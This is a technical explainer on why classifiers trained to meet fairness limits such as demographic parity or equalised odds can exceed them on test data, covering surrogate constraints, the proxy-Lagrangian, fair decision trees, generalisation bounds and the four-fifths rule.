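# Why a classifier trained to meet a fairness limit can exceed it on new data

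## What it means for a fairness limit to hold in training and fail on test data

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule, learned from past examples, that assigns each new case to a class. A lender might use one to approve or refuse loan applications, and an employer might use one to decide which job applicants to interview. A fairness constraint limits how far a classifier's decisions may differ between groups of people. People who share a characteristic covered by anti-discrimination law or company policy, such as race, sex or age, form a protected group. To keep a classifier from favouring one group, developers can choose a numerical limit and have the training procedure accept only models that stay within it. The finished model may then meet the limit on the training data but exceed it on people outside that data.

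A classifier still needs a fairness limit when the protected characteristic is withheld from it, because other features usually carry much of the same information. A postcode, for example, often carries information about race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such features redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A developer therefore has to measure the classifier's decisions for each group.

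Whether a classifier meets a fairness limit can depend on which data it is measured on. Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's parameters and the validation data to make choices about training, such as which of several settings to keep. They use the test data for neither step, so that they can measure how the model performs on cases that had no influence on it.

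### Measuring disparity

Let Ŷ = 1 stand for a favourable decision, such as an approved loan, and Y = 1 for the favourable true outcome, such as repayment. Let A record the group, 0 or 1. Three rates describe the decisions within a group a:

- Selection rate: SRₐ = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)
- True positive rate: TPRₐ = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)
- False positive rate: FPRₐ = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

Demographic parity means SR₀ = SR₁, so both groups receive favourable decisions equally often. Equal opportunity means TPR₀ = TPR₁, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds adds the condition FPR₀ = FPR₁. Hardt and colleagues introduced the last two, partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity.

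Exact equality is rare, so practitioners measure the distance from it, called the disparity or, in much of the literature, discrimination. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for the open-source package Fairlearn, gives two versions for demographic parity. The difference is the highest selection rate among the groups minus the lowest, and the ratio is the lowest divided by the highest. A difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 both mean parity. The same formulas work for true and false positive rates. Equalised odds involves both of these rates, and a common convention is to keep the worse result, meaning the larger difference or the smaller ratio, though some software averages the two.

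Suppose a lender tries out a classifier on 300 past borrowers whose repayment record it already knows.

| | Repaid, approved | Repaid, refused | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| Group 1 | 28 | 12 | 9 | 51 | 100 |

The classifier approves 100 of the 200 people in group 0 and 37 of the 100 in group 1. The other rates are calculated the same way.

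| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (selection rate) | 100/200 = 0.50 | 37/100 = 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | 80/100 = 0.80 | 28/40 = 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| False positive rate | 20/100 = 0.20 | 9/60 = 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Equalised odds (worse of the last two rates) | | | 0.10 | 0.75 |

In this example, the equalised odds difference comes from the true positive rates, and the equalised odds ratio comes from the false positive rates. To interpret a 
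claim that a model "has a disparity of 0.10", a reader therefore needs to know which measure was used and whether it is a difference or a ratio.

A perfect classifier can also satisfy one fairness measure and fail another. It would approve exactly the people who repay, which is 100 of 200 in group 0 and 40 of 100 in group 1. Its true positive rate would be 1 and its false positive rate 0 in both groups, so it would satisfy equalised odds, but its selection rates would differ by 0.10. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity for ruling out the perfect classifier whenever the outcome is correlated with the group. They add that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, provided the percentages match. Their own criteria avoid both problems, but they rely on the recorded outcome Y being accurate for both groups.

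All of these figures come from the eight counts in the first table. Calculating them doesn't require knowing which features the classifier uses or how it combines them, and Hardt and colleagues call measures with this property oblivious. They set finite-sample effects aside, reasoning that a sample is enough to estimate those eight quantities very accurately when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. But these effects can be large in the example, where only 40 people in group 1 repaid. Approving one more of them would raise the group's true positive rate by 0.025, which is half of a 0.05 limit.

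### Training under a limit

Training with a fairness limit is a constrained optimisation problem. Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the disparity of the resulting classifier, and ε for the target, which is the largest disparity the developer tells the procedure to allow. The problem is then:

minimise error(θ) over all available θ, subject to D(θ) ≤ ε.

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, state this more generally. They minimise the population average of one loss function while requiring the population averages of several others to be at most zero. A demographic parity limit fits this form as a pair of constraints, SR₀ − SR₁ − ε ≤ 0 and SR₁ − SR₀ − ε ≤ 0, which together keep the two selection rates within ε of each other. Each selection rate is an average over the whole population.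 If group 0 makes up a share p₀ of the population, SR₀ is the mean of a value that equals 1/p₀ for each selected member of group 0 and 0 for everyone else. In the lender's table p₀ is 2/3, so 100 people have the value 1.5 and the mean over all 300 is 0.50, as before.

Nobody can compute an average over the whole population, so the training procedure relies on averages over the training data and chooses θ using those same data. Cotter and colleagues say a classifier that achieves 80 per cent parity on its training examples will "not quite" achieve it at evaluation time. Because the constraint depends on the data, a model can overfit it, just as it can overfit the labels it learns to predict. The researchers conclude that developers should expect slight violations on a fresh sample from the same population.

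Even a slight error in the measured disparity can be enough for a classifier to exceed the limit on new data. Lowering the disparity usually reduces accuracy, and when it does, the most accurate model that the constraint permits has a training disparity of almost exactly ε, which leaves almost no margin for error. Many procedures also replace the true constraint with a surrogate constraint, a smooth substitute that gradient methods can handle, and a model can satisfy the surrogate while violating the true constraint.

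Constrained training is one of three broad approaches to reducing disparity. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting or relabelling examples, before an ordinary learning algorithm runs. In-processing changes the training procedure, as the constrained problem above does. Post-processing keeps the trained model but changes its decisions, for instance by setting a different approval threshold for each group. All three rely on a finite sample, so with any of them the disparity on new data can differ from the one the developer aimed for.

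### The three parts of the gap

The target-to-test gap is the test disparity minus the target. To see where it comes from, compute the same disparity measure for the same model on the training data, on the whole population and on the test data. The gap then splits exactly:

test disparity − ε = (training disparity − ε) + (population disparity − training disparity) + (test disparity − population disparity).

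Take a model with a target of 0.05, a training disparity of 0.050, a population disparity of 0.072 and a test disparity of 0.091.

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Training disparity minus target | 0.050 − 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Fairness generalisation error (population minus training) | 0.072 − 0.050 | 0.022 |
| Measurement error (test minus population) | 0.091 − 0.072 | 0.019 |
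| Target-to-test gap | 0.091 − 0.050 | 0.041 |

The optimiser worked as intended in this example, since the model meets the limit on its training data. The disparity among all the people to whom the lender might apply the model is 0.072, so overfitting of the constraint accounts for 0.022 of the gap. The remaining 0.019 is due to chance in which people were included in the test set. A larger test set would tend to shrink that part without changing the model or its effect on applicants.

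Any of the three parts can be negative, and they can cancel one another. If the same model had shown a disparity of 0.048 on a different test set, the measurement error would have been −0.024 and the gap −0.002. The model would have passed while exceeding the limit in the population by 0.022. A pass on test data is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a failure may overstate how far the model exceeds the limit in the population.

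In practice, the population disparity is the only number in the calculation that a developer cannot observe. With one training set and one test set, the lender would know only that the disparity rose by 0.041 between them, not how much of the rise came from overfitting and how much from chance. Researchers can better separate the two by holding back a very large sample, or by simulating data from a population whose properties they have set.

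The split also describes a single trained model. If the lender trained again with a different random seed or a different sample of borrowers, the new model would have its own training, population and test disparities. How much these vary depends on how stable the learning algorithm is, meaning how little its output changes when the data or the seed change. With an unstable algorithm, nearly identical inputs can produce one model that meets the limit and another that exceeds it.

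### Why a small excess can matter: the four-fifths rule

Fairness limits often come from outside the machine learning team. The best-known example in the United States is the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (EEOC, 1978). The rule thus sets a threshold of 0.80 for the demographic parity ratio. The lender's classifier, with a ratio of 0.74, would fall short of the rule if it made decisions about jobs instead of loans.

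The value of ε that matches a ratio threshold depends on the highest selection rate. A ratio of 0.80 allows a difference of 0.10 if the highest rate is 0.50, but only 0.02 if it is 0.10. Suppose the highest rate in the previous section's example is 0.25 throughout, so that the target difference of 0.05 corresponds to a ratio of exactly 0.80. The model then meets the rule on its training data, but its ratio is about 0.71 in the population and about 0.64 on the test data. An employer who had trained to the threshold would be well below it with real applicants, and the agencies examine the selection rates of those applicants.

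The guidelines also allow for chance. A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. In doubtful cases, the agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. A ratio above four-fifths may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and practically. This caution makes sense for the lender's table, where three more approvals in group 1 would raise the ratio from 0.74 to 0.80.

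The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. The EEOC projected that it would issue a final rescission of the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026. Rescission would still leave the statute's own disparate-impact liability in place, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) pointed out in July 2026.

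### Same population, and the datasets that stand in for it

The three-part split assumes that the training and test data come from the same population. If the lender opens branches in another region, or a recession changes the mix of applicants, the gap gains a fourth part, which is the disparity in the new population minus the disparity in the old one. For example, if the model's disparity were 0.100 among the new region's applicants, the move would add 0.028 to the gap before any measurement error. More training data from the old region can reduce overfitting, but cannot be relied on to remove this part. A method that keeps the gap small in experiments on one population may therefore not keep it small when the population changes.

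Most experiments on fairness constraints avoid the complication by dividing one public dataset at random into training and test parts. Four datasets recur.

| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts | Usual protected characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex or race |
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants | Reoffending within two years | Race or sex |
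| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Good or bad credit risk | Sex or age |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | High or low rate of violent crime | Racial make-up of the community |

Adult comes from the 1994 US census database. COMPAS is named after a commercial risk score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the records, from Broward County in Florida, for a 2016 investigation of that score. In Communities and Crime, unlike the others, each record describes a place instead of a person. Researchers have to choose a cut-off to turn its crime rates into two classes. Record counts vary somewhat between papers. Some researchers drop incomplete entries, which reduces Adult to 45,222 records, and a common set of filters reduces COMPAS to 6,172.

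These totals overstate how much data is available for measuring disparity. About a third of the people in Adult are women, and only about one in nine of those women earns more than $50,000. The true positive rate for women therefore depends on fewer than 1,800 of the 48,842 records, and a random split puts only a fraction of those in the test set. German Credit has only 1,000 records to divide by group, by outcome, and into training and test data.

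## Whether the trained model meets the limit on its own training data

The first part of the target-to-test gap, the training disparity minus the target, is often positive, although it never should be. This happens because gradient-based training cannot work with the disparity D(θ) directly and has to solve a slightly different problem.

### Why decision rates have no useful gradient

Most classifiers compute a score for each person and give a favourable decision when the score is zero or more. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the quantity being minimised and adjusts the parameters accordingly. A tiny change usually leaves a selection rate the same. If an adjustment raises one applicant's score from −0.30 to −0.29, for example, the lender still refuses the loan. The rate changes only when a score crosses zero, and then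 it jumps, by 0.01 in a group of 100 people. The rate's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, which their study of generalisation builds on, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) conclude that a gradient method cannot be expected to succeed on such a constraint.

Errors are yes-or-no counts too, so ordinary training minimises a smooth loss function instead. Surrogate constraints apply the same idea to fairness, but this is riskier because the real rates have to meet a specific limit, whereas a loss function only has to steer training towards models with fewer errors.

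The table shows how much one person adds to the numerator of a group's selection rate under the true count and three common substitutes.

| Score | True count | Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)) | Hinge, max(0, 1 + score) | Linear, the score itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −3 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 3 |

The hinge is never below the true count, so a cap on its average also caps the real rate. But this cap is too strict, because an applicant with a score of 3 counts four times. The problem is worse for a disparity, which is a difference between two rates. To be sure of capping SR₀ − SR₁, a surrogate has to overstate the first rate and understate the second, and the model then loses accuracy to correct a disparity that is partly an artefact of the surrogate. The sigmoid and the linear version can err in either direction,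 so a model that meets the limit under either one may be well inside the real limit or well outside it.

### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, developed a popular linear surrogate. For demographic parity it works as follows:

1. Compute each person's signed distance dᵢ from the decision boundary, which is positive on the favourable side and negative on the other.
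2. Code the person's group as zᵢ = 0 or 1, and subtract the average z̄, which is the share of people in group 1.
3. Multiply the two and average over all N people: C = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)dᵢ. This is the covariance between group and distance.
4. Minimise the usual loss subject to −c ≤ C ≤ c, where c is a threshold that the developer chooses.

In logistic regression the distance is a weighted sum of the features, so C is linear in the parameters. This makes the whole problem convex, so any local optimum is also the best solution overall, and standard solvers can find it. However, the threshold c is measured in units of score, unlike the target ε, so developers have to find by trial which value of c produces the disparity they want.

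Splitting the sum by group shows what the constraint actually controls:

C = z̄(1 − z̄) × (mean score in group 1 − mean score in group 0).

The constraint limits the difference between the groups' mean scores, while each group's selection rate depends on how many of its scores are above zero. In a simple example, a classifier has one feature x and the score x + b, where b is a constant called the intercept. Each group has four people, and b is 0.

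| | Scores | Mean score | Approved | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Group 1 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

Both means are 0, so C = 0 and the classifier satisfies even the tightest covariance constraint. Its demographic parity difference is 0.50.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that a covariance of zero does not guarantee equal selection rates, so they call their measure a proxy. They also state that equal rates imply a covariance of about zero in a large sample, but this is not true in general. If group 0 had the scores 3, 3, −1 and −1, and group 1 had 1, 1, −1 and −1, the classifier would approve half of each group, but C would be −0.25. The constraint can therefore reject a model with equal selection rates.

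For error rates, the researchers include only the distances of people the model misclassifies. The problem is then no longer convex, so the solver may miss the best solution.

Zafar and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data. An unconstrained logistic regression with an accuracy of 0.87 approved 33 per cent of one group and 74 per cent of the other. The tighter of two covariance thresholds changed these rates to 50 and 51 per cent and reduced accuracy to 0.74. Other runs left a disparity even with c set to zero. In one, the false positive rates of the two groups moved from 0.25 and 0.04 to 0.15 and 0.10. In another, a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary approved 45 per cent of one group and 37 per cent of the other. The surrogate can therefore meet its limit while the rates still differ by 0.05 or 0.08.

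The results on real data were better. The researchers split Adult and a dataset of bank customers into training and test parts five times, with about 30,000 training records each, and trained linear models under a range of thresholds. The disparity fell with the covariance, and both reached roughly zero together. On Adult, the disparity curves for training and test data nearly coincide. The researchers conclude that their classifiers did not overfit the constraint. In a separate run on Adult in which the classifier could also use sex as a feature, a disparity of 0.09 remained.

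### Where surrogates fail

In 2020 Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that such failures are not limited to contrived cases. They first proved that linear surrogates, including the covariance constraint, ignore the intercept. Adding the same constant to everyone's score changes both group means equally, so C does not move. The selection rates can change a great deal, as they do in the eight-person example:

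| Intercept b | Covariance C | Selection rate, group 0 | Selection rate, group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

The intercept largely determines how many people the lender approves overall. The constraint does not restrict the intercept, so training can set it to whatever value gives the highest accuracy, even if that value also determines which group the model favours.

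Flexible models create a second problem. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 records from Adult, varying both the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. A stricter limit reduced the disparity on test data when regularisation was strong, but the limit had no effect when regularisation was weak. They explain that a flexible model can satisfy the surrogate by changing its scores for a few selected people. In the example above, raising one approved person's score from 3 to 7 would raise the mean for group 1 by one point without changing any decision. A simple model cannot change one score that much without changing many others, which may be why the linear models of Zafar and colleagues did well.

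More elaborate surrogates did not solve the problem. The version for error rates follows the true disparity more closely, but still differs from it considerably and is not guaranteed to find the best solution. A method by Wu and co-workers does come with a guarantee, because it encloses the true disparity between an upper and a lower surrogate. On a small example dataset, however, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both surrogates even with a limit of about 1.1. A difference between two rates can never exceed 1, so a guarantee at that level rules nothing out.

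Their own method, SearchFair, still adds a surrogate to the training loss, with a weight λ, but uses the true disparity to decide when to stop. Raising λ from a low value to a high one shifts the advantage from one group to the other. The researchers prove that, under fairly mild technical conditions, the disparity changes continuously with λ, so some weight in between makes it exactly zero. SearchFair looks for that weight by repeatedly halving the range. Since it can only measure disparity on a sample, it achieves parity up to sampling error.

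The comparison covered six datasets, with ten repetitions and a target disparity of zero. SearchFair always came very close to zero, and only a method by Cotter and co-workers matched it. Linear surrogates gave reasonable results on Adult and on a Dutch census dataset when the model was linear, but did much worse with a flexible model. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, they did little to reduce disparity with either type of model. On Adult, though, every method that reached demographic parity did so with a classifier that gave almost everybody the same decision. The paper reports disparities only on test data, so these figures combine any failure to meet the target in training with overfitting and measurement error.

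### The proxy-Lagrangian

The method that matched SearchFair also uses a surrogate for some steps and the true rate for others. The violation is g(θ) = D(θ) − ε, so a model meets the limit when g(θ) is zero or less. A standard approach, named after Lagrange, multiplies the violation by a weight λ and adds it to the error, which gives the total error(θ) + λg(θ). Researchers describe this as a game in which one player changes the model's parameters θ to make the total smaller and the other changes λ to make it larger. The weight therefore rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model is below it.

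Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the first player needs a surrogate. To adjust θ, a gradient method has to know how the violation changes with θ, and the true rate gives no usable answer. To adjust λ, it only has to know the violation itself, which takes no more than counting decisions. In their proxy-Lagrangian the first player therefore uses a surrogate g̃ and the second uses the true g. With m constraints, the formulation is:

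- The first player chooses θ to minimise λ₁ error(θ) + λ₂g̃₁(θ) + … + λₘ₊₁g̃ₘ(θ).
- The second player chooses the weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1, to maximise λ₂g₁(θ) + … + λₘ₊₁gₘ(θ).

Suppose the target is 0.05 and the current model has a true disparity of 0.04, but the surrogate gives 0.30. If both players used the surrogate, the violation would be 0.25, and the second player would keep raising the weight, which would reduce accuracy. With the true rate, the violation is −0.01, so the second player lowers the weight. Training still uses the surrogate to set the direction in which the parameters move, but it uses the true disparity to set how strongly they are pushed that way.

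The method returns a randomised classifier because, with neural networks and other non-convex models, there may be no single model on which both players can settle. Suppose there are only two models to choose from, and both favour the same group. Model A has an error of 0.14 and a disparity of 0.09, and model B has an error of 0.18 and a disparity of 0.01. In the simple version of the game with one weight, A has the smaller total when λ is below 0.5. But A exceeds the target of 0.05, so λ rises past 0.5 and the first player switches to B. B is inside the limit, so λ falls and the cycle starts again. Choosing between A and B at random for each decision, with equal probability, gives an average disparity of 0.05 and an average error of 0.16, which meets the limit with fewer errors than B alone.

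Cotter and colleagues prove that a suitable random mixture of the models from T rounds of training is nearly optimal and nearly within the limits, and that the remaining violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The mixture's accuracy is nearly optimal only in comparison with the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints, which may be stricter than the real ones. For non-convex models, the proof also assumes a procedure that can find an almost perfect θ in each round, but in practice people use ordinary gradient descent instead.

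A mixture of hundreds of models is awkward to store and test, so the researchers shrink it. They measure every model's error and violations on the training data, then solve a linear program for the probabilities that give the lowest error within the limits. The solution needs at most m + 1 models. But they concede that a random decision may feel less fair to the people it affects. They also tried keeping only the best single model from training. It carries no guarantee, but on test data it was never worse than the corresponding mixture on both error and violation at once.

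### Training and test violations in seven tasks

Cotter and colleagues tested twelve variants of constrained training on three public datasets and four tasks from Google. For each model, they report the violation of the constraint it breaks most. The violation on the training data corresponds to the first part of the gap, and the difference between the test and training violations reflects overfitting and measurement error together. The table compares two randomised classifiers after the final step, one from a procedure in which both players use a hinge surrogate and the other from the proxy-Lagrangian.

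| Task | What the constraints limit | Training records | Hinge for both: training | Hinge for both: test | Proxy-Lagrangian: training | Proxy-Lagrangian: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Selection rates by age | 31,647 | 0.000 | −0.003 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Adult | True positive rates by race and sex | 34,189 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.056 |
| COMPAS | True positive rates by race and sex | 4,320 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
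| Business matching | True positive rates by country, and accuracy | 11,560 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Map searches | Accuracy by region | 420,000 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| Filtering results | Lost correct decisions by region | 1,282,532 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

Most training violations are zero because the linear program uses the whole allowance whenever it can. The paper gives only one violation for the seventh task, measured on a special set of carefully labelled examples, so that task has no comparable pair.

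In the two exceptions, the trained model exceeded the limit on its own training data. On map searches, the hinge procedure left a training violation of 0.018, almost the same as the 0.019 of a model without constraints. The proxy-Lagrangian removed the violation and also made fewer errors. On Adult, the proxy-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by 0.018 in training, and its test violation of 0.056 was no better than that of the unconstrained model. Cotter and colleagues point to the small number of Black people with high incomes in the data, 345 in the training set and 179 in the test set.

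The training violation also depends on how developers pick the final model. On COMPAS, the last model from the hinge procedure had a training violation of 0.128, compared with 0.115 for a model trained without a constraint. The researchers' plots for that dataset show error and violations rising and falling repeatedly during training, as in the example of models A and B. A developer who stops at an arbitrary point may therefore end up with one of the worst models in the cycle.

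Business matching, the task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business, produced the largest gap between training and test data. The constraints required a true positive rate of at least 95 per cent in each of 16 countries, and separately for chains and for other businesses. Another constraint required accuracy on other businesses to be within ten percentage points of accuracy on chains. Like limits on selection rates, these constraints depend on counts within groups.

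Across the eight variants in which the second player used the true rates, training violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 and test violations from 0.075 to 0.193. Five variants came within 0.003 of meeting every constraint on the training data but had test violations between 0.075 and 0.090. Almost all of that excess must come from overfitting and measurement error. Some of the countries had very little data, and reporting the worst of 19 constraints tends to select one whose measured violation is high by chance. The variant with the largest test violation, 0.193, already had a violation of 0.095 in training, so poor optimisation accounts for about half of its test violation.

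The hinge variants stayed closer to the limits on this task, with test violations between −0.008 and 0.042, but their test errors were higher, at 25 to 34 per cent against 17 to 21 per cent for the other eight. They were stricter than the limits required, which gave them an unplanned safety margin. Because of such trade-offs, Cotter and colleagues call the comparison between the two approaches on test data inconclusive. A later version of the method also gives the two players different data.

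### Exact search over small decision trees

Some models can be trained without surrogates. A decision tree classifies people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has ever missed a payment. If the features are binary and the tree is limited to two or three questions deep, the number of possible trees is finite. A solver can search them using real counts of decisions and exclude every tree whose training disparity exceeds the target.

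*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called FairOCT. FairOCT describes the tree with variables that record which feature each branching point tests, which decision each end point gives, and which path each training record takes. The number of approvals in a group is a sum of path variables, so a limit on the difference between two groups' selection rates becomes a pair of linear inequalities. The same approach works for true and false positive rates. A solver for mixed-integer optimisation, meaning problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, looks for the tree that classifies the most records correctly while satisfying the inequalities.

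A solution always exists, because a tree that gives everyone the same decision has no disparity. The fairness limit also holds if the solver runs out of time, since any tree it returns has to satisfy the constraints, though a more accurate tree may exist. The solver nearly always reached the three-hour time limit for trees three questions deep. For the Adult dataset, the researchers reduced the training data to 2,700 records to keep the computation manageable.

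Jo and colleagues tried limits from 0.01 to 0.55 on COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, with five random splits of each dataset. Test disparities on COMPAS ranged from 0 to about 0.3. FairOCT regularly produced trees with test disparities below 0.05, while the competing methods did so less consistently, which the researchers attribute to FairOCT's hard limit. At equal disparity, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than FairOCT's trees. The main results are plots of test accuracy against test disparity, averaged within bands 0.05 wide. The paper has no table of training and test disparities for each limit, so readers cannot tell how often a tree trained to a limit of 0.05 exceeded it on test data.

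van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, reach the same kind of solution much faster. Their method, STreeD, finds the best subtrees separately and then combines them. Demographic parity seems unsuited to this, because a subtree that favours one group may be acceptable if another subtree favours the other. The researchers get round the problem by keeping two running totals. For the first total, each end point of the tree adds one of two amounts:

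- If it approves people, it adds the share of group 0 that ends up there.
- If it refuses people, it adds the share of group 1 that ends up there.

Over the whole tree, the total is SR₀ + (1 − SR₁), or 1 + (SR₀ − SR₁), so keeping it at or below 1 + ε keeps SR₀ − SR₁ at or below ε. The lender's classifier, with selection rates of 0.50 and 0.37, would have a total of 0.50 + 0.63 = 1.13, which exceeds the 1.05 allowed under a limit of 0.05. The second total swaps the groups and so limits SR₁ − SR₀. Neither total can fall as the tree grows, so STreeD can discard a subtree as soon as one of them exceeds 1 + ε.

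Van der Linden and colleagues trained decision trees up to three questions deep on 12 datasets, limiting the demographic parity difference on the training data to 0.01. STreeD was several orders of magnitude faster than two mixed-integer methods. The main comparison is of running time, not of how the trees' disparity changes between training and test data.

Either method guarantees that the first part of the gap is zero or negative. If a tree trained to a limit of 0.01 had a disparity of 0.04 on test data, neither a surrogate nor unfinished optimisation could be the cause. Overfitting and measurement error would together have to account for at least 0.03.

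## How training overfits a fairness constraint

An exact solver can keep the training disparity within the target, but the population disparity may still exceed it. The fairness generalisation error is the population disparity minus the training disparity. If a developer picked a model before seeing the training data, this error would be negative about as often as positive. Training makes positive values more likely because it uses the training disparity to decide which models to reject.

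### Why the chosen model tends to be a lucky one

Suppose a lender has 20 candidate models and a target of 0.05. Every candidate has a population disparity of 0.08, so none of them should pass. The training data contain about 860 people from each group. With selection rates near 0.5, the training disparity then has a standard error of about 0.024, which is the typical size of the deviation that chance produces. If the deviations are independent across candidates and follow a normal distribution, the calculation goes as follows:

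1. A candidate appears to meet the limit when chance lowers its disparity by at least 0.03, or 1.25 standard errors. The probability of this is about 0.106.
2. The probability that all 20 candidates fail is (1 − 0.106)²⁰, or about 0.11.
3. The probability that at least one candidate appears to pass is therefore about 0.89.

Candidates that pass have an average training disparity just under 0.04, but each still has a population disparity of 0.08. The fairness generalisation error is therefore about 0.04, even though the optimiser worked correctly.

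The probability of a false pass rises with the number of candidates and falls with the amount of data:

| Candidates | 860 people per group | 3,440 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.46 |

Selecting for accuracy makes this worse. Suppose the lender has one more candidate, which has a population disparity of 0.03 but makes more errors than the other 20. A procedure that picks the most accurate model among those that appear to pass will reject this one whenever any of the 20 appears to pass, which happens about nine times in ten. The lender then gets a model that exceeds the limit even though one that meets it was available.

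Real training procedures search a continuous range of parameters instead of a list of 20 models. Models with similar parameters make almost the same decisions, so chance in the training data affects their measured fairness in nearly the same way, and a million parameter settings may amount to far fewer independent candidates. The risk of overfitting the constraint therefore depends on how many different patterns of decisions the models can produce.

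### Bounds from model complexity and group size

Statisticians usually deal with the selection effect by bounding the error of every candidate at once, so that the bound holds whichever one the procedure picks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits the error for a single model. If a group has nₐ members, the probability that its measured selection rate is wrong by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nₐt²). Adding up these probabilities for N candidates and two groups gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all the candidates together:

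population disparity − training disparity ≤ √(ln(4N/δ) / 2n₀) + √(ln(4N/δ) / 2n₁).

For 20 candidates, 860 people per group and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.13, much more than the 0.04 in the lender's example, because the bound has to cover the worst case. With 2,000 candidates it rises only to 0.17, since N enters through a logarithm. Group sizes matter more. If the same 1,720 people were split into groups of 1,548 and 172, the bound for 20 candidates would be 0.20, with three-quarters of it coming from the smaller group.

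When the number of models is infinite, a measure of complexity replaces ln N. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of people to whom the models can assign every possible combination of decisions. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) uses it in a related guarantee about the error rates of individuals, and the required sample size grows polynomially with the VC dimension. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, describes how closely the models can match random labels. *Fair Regression* (2019) bounds the gap between training and population loss by twice this quantity plus terms that shrink roughly as 1/√n. The corresponding bound for a disparity grows with complexity and shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size.

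These bounds suit methods that work with actual decision rates and meet the target closely in training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used one. The method reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary classification problems in which each training record has its own penalties for a positive and a negative decision. A standard learning algorithm can solve each problem because the two penalties can be converted into a label and a weight.

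The lender's table of 300 borrowers, 200 in group 0 and 100 in group 1, shows where the costs come from. Suppose the current model favours group 0, the constraint SR₀ − SR₁ ≤ ε has weight λ = 0.2, and a wrong decision costs 1. Approving someone in group 0 raises the disparity, which adds 0.2 × 300/200 = 0.3 to the cost of approval. Approving someone in group 1 lowers the disparity, which subtracts 0.2 × 300/100 = 0.6 from that cost.

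| Borrower | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Resulting label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repaid | 0.3 | 1 | Approve | 0.7 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 1.3 | 0 | Refuse | 1.3 |
| Group 1, repaid | −0.6 | 1 | Approve | 1.6 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 0.4 | 0 | Refuse | 0.4 |

If λ rose above one third, the label of a group 1 borrower who defaulted would change to "approve". The procedure adjusts λ according to how far the current model is from the limit, retrains, and finally returns a randomised classifier with the lowest training error within the constraints. Each member of the smaller group has twice as much influence on the disparity as each member of the larger group, so a few unusual borrowers in group 1 can change which model the procedure returns.

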